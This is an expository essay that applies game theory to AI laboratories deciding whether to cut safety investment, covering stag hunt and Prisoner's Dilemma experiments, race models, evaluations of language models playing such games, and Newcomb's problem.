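In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived the even chances from slight uncertainty about the payoffs, rather than assuming them. Suppose both laboratories know every payoff except the one for cutting alone, and each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that. A laboratory whose estimate is clearly above 3 will cut, because it thinks cutting strictly dominates. If a laboratory's estimate is just below 3, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival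 will cut. At those odds, the expected payoff is about 1 for keeping and about 2 for cutting, so this laboratory should cut too. A laboratory with a slightly lower estimate can then reason in the same way about rivals with higher estimates.

The chain continues until the estimate falls to 1, where keeping and cutting do equally well against a rival that is as likely to keep as to cut. Two laboratories that both put the payoff at about 2 should therefore both cut, even though each is almost certain it is in a stag hunt. Theorists call games with this kind of private uncertainty global games. In two-player games with two options each, the argument selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

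The conclusion depends heavily on what kind of doubt the laboratories have. If both learn the payoff from a public announcement, and each knows that the other heard it, both equilibria return. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that small doubts of other kinds can single out any rationalizable option, including keeping. The argument also requires the players to reason through many steps to get from 3 down to 2 if estimates are accurate to within 0.01. A laboratory that expects its rival to stop after the first few steps has no reason to cut.

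### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used the payoffs of the stag hunt above, multiplied by ten, plus 60. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners. 40% of the time, they chose the option corresponding to keeping, and both players in a pair chose it 21% of the time. Across this game and two riskier versions, the rate fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two.

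Larger groups do much worse. The best-known evidence is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). As Crawford describes the experiment, 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30; if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while anyone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and all the players preferred the equilibrium with the highest effort.

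First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had dropped to the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made an effort of 7 weakly dominant. This time 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the same people had just shown that they understood the game, and they seem instead to have been afraid of what the others would do.

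That fear was reasonable. If everyone in a group will pick either 7 or 1, a player should pick 7 only if there is a better than even chance that nobody else picks 1. With 14 other players choosing independently, each of them would have to be about 95% likely to pick 7. Similarly, if ten laboratories had the stag hunt payoffs above and any one that cut would spoil the result for the rest, each would have to be nearly 96% sure that each of the others would not cut. When van Huyck and colleagues put people in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but those players could also influence what their partner did next. In pairs that changed every round, effort drifted without a clear trend.

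Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version, usually with groups of nine, in which earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious person couldn't lower everyone's earnings. With a few minor exceptions, every group settled on the median of its first round. Precedent can evidently work as a focal point even when it began by accident.

The threshold doesn't fully determine what people do. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three stag hunts in which the risky option was worth choosing only if a player was at least 80% sure the other would choose it too. The games differed in how large the loss from a wrong guess was relative to the gain from moving from the worse equilibrium to the better one. By the eighth round, 71% chose the risky option in the game where the relative loss was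 smallest, 55% in the middle game, and 31% where it was largest. Those rates come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which 70 students played 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In the game with the same 2/3 threshold as the running example, the share choosing the risky option fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the last. In the game with the lowest threshold, about 24%, that share rose from 84% to 97%.

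Risk dominance predicted the general pattern but not the details. In the last round, half the students chose the risky option in a game where they needed to be 80% sure their partner would choose it too, but only 40% chose it in a game where they needed to be 47% sure. In a third game, with a threshold of 43%, more than 90% of one group ended up choosing the risky option, compared with less than 20% of another.

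Choices also depended on the setting. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students only one of the 16 games, with a threshold of 62%, those students chose the risky option more often over time. Among the students who played all 16, the risky option's share in that game fell from 47% to 20%. So even a laboratory that knew the payoffs exactly could only roughly predict its rival's choice from them. It would do better to look at how its rival and others in the industry have behaved in similar situations.

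### Trust, messages and mediators

A promise from B can change A's forecast, but whether it should change A's choice depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a promise that raises p from 50% to 90% turns keeping from a mistake into the best reply. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the same promise doesn't change what A should do.

Robert Aumann doubted in 1990 that promises would help even in a stag hunt like this one. A laboratory that plans to cut still wants its rival to keep, since it then gets 2 instead of 1. It would therefore promise to keep regardless of what it intended to do, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. Joseph Farrell replied that this depends on timing. If a laboratory makes its promise before it decides what to do, and expects its rival to believe the promise, keeping is its best reply.

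Charness tested this by letting one player in each pair send a note saying which option they intended to choose. With the running example's payoffs, both players chose to keep in 84% of pairs, compared with 21% without notes. The success rate was almost the same in riskier versions, where players needed to be more than 85% sure the other would keep too. When senders in one of these versions made their choice before writing the note, coordination was much less reliable, as Farrell had suggested.

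Messages had almost no effect on cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Senders said 79% of the time that they would cooperate, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative, and both players cooperated in two of 90 pairs. Messages don't always get players to cooperate in stag hunts either. Charness reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players could send messages, and the risky option rose only from 19% to 42% of choices.

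Besides passing on promises, a mediator can choose a combination of options at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tell each player which option to take. If every player does best by following this advice when the others follow theirs, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that *On the Value of Correlation* (2012) credits to Aumann's papers of 1974 and 1987. A traffic light is one example. In Crawford's crossroads game, drivers who can't tell their roles apart and go or stop at random succeed only half the time. If a light shows green to one and red to the other, they always succeed, and neither gains by ignoring it.

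In the stag hunt, a mediator can advise both laboratories to keep, and each does best by complying if it expects the other to comply. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, advice to keep does not work. Suppose the mediator sometimes tells A to keep. A may then infer something about what B has been told and revise p. But cutting is better by 2 for every p, so A should ignore the advice. Keeping therefore has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium.

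The same proof works for any strictly dominated option in any game. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) uses this as one of the properties that together single out correlated equilibrium from all other solution concepts. Making the laboratories decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its advice would not help either. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that when one option is strictly dominant, even this looser arrangement can recommend only that option.

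Whether dominance is strict or weak matters here because, as *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes, a correlated equilibrium can give some probability to a weakly dominated option. If a laboratory that keeps while its rival cuts gets 1 instead of −1, a mediator can tell A to keep and B to cut, because A gets 1 whether it keeps or cuts. But the mediator can't get both to keep, because A would do better by cutting if it thought there was any chance that B had also been told to keep.

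Talking can still help if it turns the game into a stag hunt. This could happen, for example, if a laboratory's staff would feel guilty about breaking a promise, or if a mediator offers to punish cheating. But if the payoffs stay the same, talking can't make keeping a promise a best reply.

Experience in one game doesn't seem to carry over to the other either. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play repeated versions of both games with anonymous, changing partners. Groups that had learned to coordinate well in the stag hunt didn't go on to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't make groups coordinate less well in the stag hunt.

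### How language models choose

Companies increasingly use AI systems as agents, which may face both kinds of game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, since superseded, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios that a language model wrote based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival state will do. The scenarios described the payoffs in words, and each model played both sides. The table gives results for five of the models and the average for all 15.

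| Percentage of choices that were best for the total payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 70 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 87 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 91 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 91 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 26 | 87 | 85 |
| Average of all 15 models | 47 | 57 | 77 | 80 |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the textbook pattern, usually defecting where defection was dominant and cooperating where trust could lead to a better outcome. GPT-5.2 cooperated almost twice as often in the Prisoner's Dilemma as in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus also cooperated less in the stag hunt, where an agent that expects the other player to cooperate has no reason to defect. Perhaps the models responded more to the subject matter of a scenario than to its payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories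 from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and showed only the numbers, the models defected about 91% of the time.

In the pure coordination games, where the two sides only had to match, the models often picked whichever option came first. Shuffling the order lowered their success rate by about 10 percentage points, from 85%. Position had worked as a focal point, but it fails when two agents see the options in different orders.

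Cobben and colleagues also changed the prompts for six models to describe institutions that might help, including a trusted mediator who gives each side private advice. The mediator had the largest effect, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93% across all the games. Prisoner's Dilemmas make up almost a third of the scenarios, so the models must have cooperated in at least roughly three quarters of them, even if they got the best outcome in every other game. They were therefore following advice that they would have done better to ignore, given the payoffs described. That may be welcome if the other side also follows the advice, but a side that doesn't can exploit them.

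In Chicken, promises raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. When models learned that the other side would give way, they often pressed ahead, which is the best reply if the other side keeps its word. But both sides had received the same assurance, so sometimes both pressed ahead.

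## Whether cutting safety investment is really dominant

The payoffs so far have been arbitrary, and lowering just one of them turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Which game better describes the race between laboratories depends on how much a laboratory gains by winning, how much safety work slows it down, and how dangerous a rushed system would be. Several researchers have modeled the race using these quantities. Their models differ on which game the laboratories are in, mostly because of a few assumptions that are easy to spot once we write out the calculations.

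### A prize and a shared danger

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The model applies equally to two laboratories. Exactly one competitor wins the race and receives A, and the other receives B (in this section, A and B are payoffs, not laboratories). If both make the same choice about safety investment, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts its investment, the one that maintains it wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If at least one cuts, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between great powers.

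Suppose the rival keeps its safety investment. Cutting raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also imposes the cost c on both laboratories. Now suppose the rival cuts. Cutting then raises the laboratory's chance of winning from x to 0.5, which is worth the same amount, and adds no further cost because the rival's cut has already imposed c on both.

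Cutting is therefore strictly dominant if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Both laboratories would still prefer that they both keep their safety investment, which saves each of them c, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is larger, each laboratory does best by matching the other, and the game is a stag hunt.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. A laboratory's payoffs are then as follows.

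| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **Cut** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Cutting safety investment is strictly dominant only when c is below 16. If c is 10, cutting yields 66 rather than 60 when the other player keeps investing, and 50 rather than 34 when the other player also cuts. If c is 30, cutting no longer dominates, because it yields 46 rather than 60 when the other player keeps investing.

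Even a small chance of disaster could bring c to 16. Winning is worth 80 more than losing here, so a disaster ten times as bad as losing the race would be a loss of 800, and a 2% chance of it would be an expected loss of 16. The switching point is also very sensitive to x. If safety work slows a laboratory so little that it would still win 45% of the time against a rival that cut safety, the switch comes at c = 4. How much time safety testing takes may matter as much as how dangerous the systems are, and it is probably easier to measure.

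Once c rises above 16, cutting safety investment is no longer strictly dominant. The laboratories could then both keep it, but that does not make it likely that they will. In the resulting stag hunt, a laboratory should keep its investment only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 16/c. That threshold is 94% if c is 17 and 80% if c is 20. Cutting remains risk dominant until c reaches 32.

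### How the danger adds up

In this model, one laboratory that cuts safety investment is as dangerous as two, so a laboratory adds no danger by cutting if its rival already has. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change, and changing it makes a big difference.

Suppose each cut contributes half of c. Cutting safety investment then gains a laboratory 16 − c/2 whatever its rival does, so cutting dominates if c is below 32 and keeping the investment dominates if c is above 32. The game is no longer a stag hunt for any value of c, and a laboratory never needs to predict what its rival will do.

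The running example has this structure. Both laboratories get 3 if neither cuts. Each cut transfers 3 from the rival to the laboratory that cuts, and adds danger that lowers both payoffs by 1. A laboratory that cuts alone therefore gets 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, its rival gets 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, and each gets 3 − 2 = 1 if both cut. Keeping would become dominant if the danger from a single cut lowered each laboratory's payoff by more than 3.

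The danger might instead grow faster than the number of cuts. People trying to contain the damage might manage one careless laboratory but be overwhelmed by two. If one cut lowers each laboratory's payoff by 10 and two cuts lower it by 40, a laboratory gains 6 by cutting when its rival keeps its safety investment but loses 14 by cutting when its rival also cuts, which makes this a game of Chicken. So the same prize and the same effect of safety work on speed can produce any of these games, depending on how much a second reckless laboratory adds to the danger from the first.

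### A race in many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also considered a race that ends when AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. In each round before that, the laboratories earn an interim payoff from ordinary progress. If each laboratory picks a policy at the start and sticks to it, the value of a policy is its payoff when AGI arrives plus its interim payoff multiplied by the expected number of rounds before then.

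Suppose c is 10, so that cutting alone gains a laboratory 6 when AGI arrives. If each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, the laboratories can expect nine rounds before it arrives. Mutual keeping is then an equilibrium if a laboratory earns at least 0.67 more in each of those rounds by keeping alongside its rival than by cutting alone, perhaps because customers pay for reliability. If the chance is only 50%, the laboratories can expect one round before AGI, and that per-round advantage has to be at least 6.

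A long wait therefore encourages caution only if caution earns more money in the meantime. If cutting also earns more, a longer race increases the temptation to cut. The model also leaves out one of the main worries about racing, which is that it could bring AGI sooner. In the model, cutting improves a laboratory's chance of arriving first but doesn't change when AGI arrives.

The result changes again if each laboratory can respond to the other's earlier choices. If a single cut would lead both to cut from then on, both keeping their safety investment is an equilibrium at c = 10, even with no interim payoffs, as long as each round has at least a 37.5% chance of passing without AGI.

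### How likely a disaster has to be

The loss c combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. To separate them, suppose the laboratories are deciding whether to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it. Here, keeping safety investment means holding off, and cutting it means building.

If neither laboratory builds a system, each gets 0. If a laboratory builds a system that stays under control, it gets W and its rival gets −W. With probability d, the system escapes control and both get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system affects the payoffs.

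If the rival holds back, building yields (1 − d)W − d|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss, and holding back yields 0. Building is then better only if d is below W / (W + |D|). If the rival builds, holding back yields −(1 − d)W − d|D|, while building yields −d|D| because the equal chances of W and −W cancel out, so building is better. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

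If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size. Much of the argument about whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore about this ratio. Someone who thinks the winner could cure most diseases and settle the long-run future according to its own values may not accept that extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good.

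Here too, a laboratory just above the threshold should hold back only if it is very confident that its rival will too. With the ratio at nine, it needs to be 90% sure if the disaster risk is 11%, but only 44% sure if the risk is 20%.

The threshold doesn't depend on the laboratories being evenly matched or on how bad losing is. It comes from comparing building alone with neither building, and nobody loses a race in either case. Fear of a rival's victory therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, though it does mean a laboratory must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

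Unequal odds of winning matter when the risk is low. A laboratory with an 80% chance of winning prefers racing over mutual restraint if the risk is below 6.25%. It is then in a Deadlock game and would turn down an agreement that its weaker rival would welcome.

The assumption that only the winner's system matters has a larger effect on the result. Suppose instead that both systems get built and each independently has a probability d of causing the disaster. Joining a race then adds to the danger, so if a rival builds, building is the better reply only when d is below W/|D|, which is 11.1% when |D| is nine times W. The game is now a stag hunt only when d is between 10% and 11.1%, and above that range holding back dominates.

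Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed the same assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found that doing so made races more dangerous. They started from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team decides how much capability to give up for safety, the team with the most capability left wins, and the winner's safety level determines the risk of disaster. In their version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Giving the loser's safety more weight increases the danger because weaker teams tend to take fewer precautions and each team can rely on the other's caution.

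The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the second system. In the calculation above, the second system adds its own danger, so a laboratory that builds makes things worse even if its rival has already built. In the weighted average, the loser's share of responsibility reduces the winner's, so each team's own caution achieves less. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether a second unsafe system adds much risk once the first exists. It probably does if the likely disasters are accidents and misuse, but probably adds little if the first superintelligence could stop anyone else from building another.

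### If the rival will cut anyway

People who oppose slowing down usually argue that if any firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. If the argument is right, no agreement to hold back would last.

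This could mean that cutting is the rival's dominant option, in which case the rival will cut no matter what anyone promises. Or it could be a forecast that the rival will cut because it doesn't trust us. In a stag hunt, that forecast is also a good reason to cut, but inspections or a record of restraint could change it. We can't tell which of these is true from evidence that rivals are racing now, because laboratories race both in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a stag hunt where they don't trust each other to hold back.

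Tan (2025) formalizes the pessimistic case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin. Because ruin lowers both players' payoffs equally, it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the other do so, and even a very large catastrophe deters neither player. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a net loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

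This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that a large enough danger makes restraint stable. But in their table, too, the gain from cutting against a rival that cuts is 16 whatever c is. Tan says the results differ because Abraham and colleagues describe players before a race begins, while in his model the race is under way and the opponent accelerates by default. In effect, Tan analyses only the right-hand column of the table, where the rival cuts. Cutting is the best reply there, but a large enough danger makes keeping better in the left-hand column, so cutting isn't dominant.

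The cancellation also requires the risk of ruin to be the same whether or not a player joins the race. If a second rushed system adds to that risk, a player can have reason to wait even when its rival is racing.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and that it is harder to coordinate than past arms control on most of eight dimensions. However, AI development has that structure only if certain payoff conditions hold, including that cutting safety investment is dominant. Coordination could be harder than in past arms control even if AI development were a stag hunt, especially with many laboratories, since any one of them could endanger all the others.

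### When firms can watch each other

In the models so far, a laboratory mostly makes the decision once. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed.

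There is no risk while the more advanced firm's system is at or below this threshold. Above it, there is a hazard, meaning a probability per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can increase with the distance above the threshold, and a pause doesn't remove it until safety catches up. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms care only about profit.

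Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. Firms that race always go at full speed. Firms that pace move forward together at the speed of the safety threshold once they are level, and a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up. In one of their examples, the threshold rises at half of full speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and above 1, only pacing is.

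These cutoffs come from how fast profits grow. In the example, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit growth by 2, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by 1. Racing instead of pacing adds half a unit of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow faster by 0.5, which is worth the danger only if the hazard is below 0.5. If a firm races alone, its profits grow faster by 1, which is worth the danger if the hazard is below 1.

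The same cutoffs appear if each firm chooses once between racing and pacing, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold and the other figures are as in the example. Racing alone is then worth 0.417, mutual pacing 0.400, mutual racing 0.345 and pacing alone 0.256, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the calculation for other hazards gives the following results.

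| Hazard above the safety threshold | Single unseen choice | Firms that watch and respond |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Stag hunt | Only pacing is an equilibrium |

In the middle range, firms that can watch and respond to each other no longer have a dominant option, because each firm's best choice depends on what its rival will do. A firm that speeds up can't stay ahead of a rival that still paces, because the rival will speed up too. Above 1, watching also solves the coordination problem. A leader that slows down makes the whole industry safe for a while, which is worthwhile even if its rival never slows down.

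Below 0.5, both firms prefer a race, so neither would gain from an agreement to avoid one. The public may view the race very differently, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would race in fewer cases if they cared about those wider losses.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, whether the firms pace can depend on where they start. If their systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, they race, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean a long period of danger with no growth.

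All this depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival responds, and keep it afterwards. Pacing can't be an equilibrium with any delay when the hazard is low, can be one with any delay when the hazard is high, and in between requires a short enough delay. With the figures above, the longest delay that allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. So openness about unreleased systems is most valuable when the danger is moderate, and it achieves nothing when the firms think the danger is small.

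Emery and colleagues are less confident that openness helps. In their model, laboratories may learn a rival's capability before choosing how much to spend on safety. If they learn that one side is far ahead, both feel less pressure to cut safety, but if they learn that they are nearly level, both cut it. Openness makes the race more dangerous if a tiny lead guarantees victory, as in the 2016 model, but often makes it safer if luck also affects who wins. The two papers consider different information. Knowing how strong a rival is can make a laboratory more anxious to beat it, while knowing that a rival hasn't secretly sped up removes a reason to speed up.

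### People and language models in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A round paid 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and if they tied, each won 50.

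Only the winner risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a single round is a Deadlock, in which Unsafe dominates and both players earn more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback changes the game. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping a setback. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the maximum risk is above 13.2%. Always choosing Unsafe remains the best reply to a player who always chooses Safe until the maximum risk reaches 51.5%, and to one who always chooses Unsafe until it reaches 92.1%. If these were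 the only two strategies, the three groups would have faced the following games.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Game | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

In the stag hunt with a maximum risk of 60%, a player should always choose Safe only if they are at least 68% sure that the other player will too. In the one with a maximum risk of 90%, being 3% sure is enough. Yet the groups playing the two games chose Unsafe equally often. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that the higher risk would make people more cautious, but the data didn't support it. A separate test of the players' willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

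Part of the explanation may be that players had more than two strategies. Someone who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in every other round finishes half a step ahead of an opponent who always chooses Safe. Even in the 90% group, this carries only about a 10% risk of a setback in a nine-round race. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can use such strategies. A laboratory might try to stay just ahead of a careful rival by skipping one precaution, and a table with only two options would not show this.

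The other player's last move predicted people's choices much better than the risk did. In a version of the analysis without interaction terms, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the other player had just chosen it. People might play a stag hunt this way, but they could also have been retaliating. The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe when both had chosen Safe in the previous round, but in the simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance. Their participants also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one side's recklessness endangers both.

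Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices were close to those recommended in the table, while the human players' choices were very different.

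These rates may be a poor guide to how a model would behave elsewhere. For most of the models, Pham and colleagues also varied a sentence in the prompt that described the company executive's willingness to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game's rules and payoffs. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking choice isn't enough to show that a model has correctly identified which game it is in.

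### When the laboratories disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides estimate the danger in the same way, and they name this as a limitation. In their model, with a prize of 100 for the winner and 20 for the loser, suppose one laboratory puts c at 10 and the other at 30. The confident laboratory sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it will cut safety investment regardless of what it expects its rival to do. The worried laboratory sees a stag hunt, in which it should keep its safety investment if it is more than 53% sure that its rival will do the same.

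If the worried laboratory knows its rival's estimate, this is the "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, and both should cut. By its own estimate, the worried laboratory gets 30 instead of the 60 it would have got if both had kept their safety investment, while the confident laboratory thinks it has lost only 10. Cutting is the worried laboratory's best reply even if it sincerely believes its own warnings, because the danger will come whether or not it cuts. Outsiders may still conclude that it never believed the warnings.

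Two worried laboratories can both cut safety investment if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose both put c at 30, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other's estimate is above 16, and an 80% chance that a worried rival would trust it enough to keep its safety investment. Each then thinks there is a 48% chance that the other will keep, which is too low, so both cut.

Laboratories may also disagree about whose system is dangerous, and slight overconfidence in their own systems is enough to make cutting safety investment look dominant to both. In the choice about superintelligence, suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each laboratory thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. Each then prefers building alone to neither building, and both building to letting the rival build alone, so each sees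 a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they agreed that both systems had a 12.5% chance, the average, they would be in a stag hunt.

Disagreement about the danger becomes a bigger problem as the number of laboratories grows. If one cut is enough to endanger everyone, the most confident laboratory decides how much danger all of them face. With ten laboratories, each with an independent 10% chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to see cutting as dominant, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will.

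Laboratories can't fix this just by telling each other how worried they are, because even a confident laboratory has a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as one that plans to cut has a reason to promise not to. Test results that both can check would be more useful, because they could bring the two estimates together and let each laboratory know that the other has seen the same evidence. Both would then keep their safety investment only if the evidence showed that the danger was large. If it showed that c was 10, the worried laboratory would learn that it had been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

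## Choosing when the other agent is likely to choose as you do

Suppose laboratories A and B face the original Prisoner's Dilemma and are very alike. Their managers learned the business at the same companies, read the same forecasts and consult the same AI model. If A decides to cut its safety investment, it has good reason to think that B is doing the same. Neither laboratory can influence the other's choice, so every premise of the dominance argument is still true. But A's choice is now evidence about B's, and it isn't obvious that A should ignore that evidence.

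Most game theorists ignore the possibility that one player's choice is evidence about the other's. As Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, the standard theory assumes that if players' choices are causally independent, each player will also treat them as evidentially independent. Two views of rational choice disagree about what to do when that assumption fails. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the option with the best expected effects, while according to evidential decision theory, one should choose the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

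### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have mostly argued about this kind of choice through a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this.

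*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000, while one who takes both can expect $11,000. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

Evidential decision theorists usually favor taking one box, because they calculate an option's expected payoff from the probability of each outcome given that the agent chooses that option. Causal decision theorists take both boxes. Since the agent can't change what is in the opaque box, these theorists use the same probability that it contains the million for both options. The expected payoff of taking both boxes is then $1,000 higher, whatever that probability is.

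A choice can correlate with something it doesn't cause even without a predictor. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests voting as perhaps the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains some people who think like you.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it. Each also gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand.

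In both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent is offered a thousand and might also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. The only difference is that the million depends on a prediction about her in Newcomb's problem and on what the other prisoner does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

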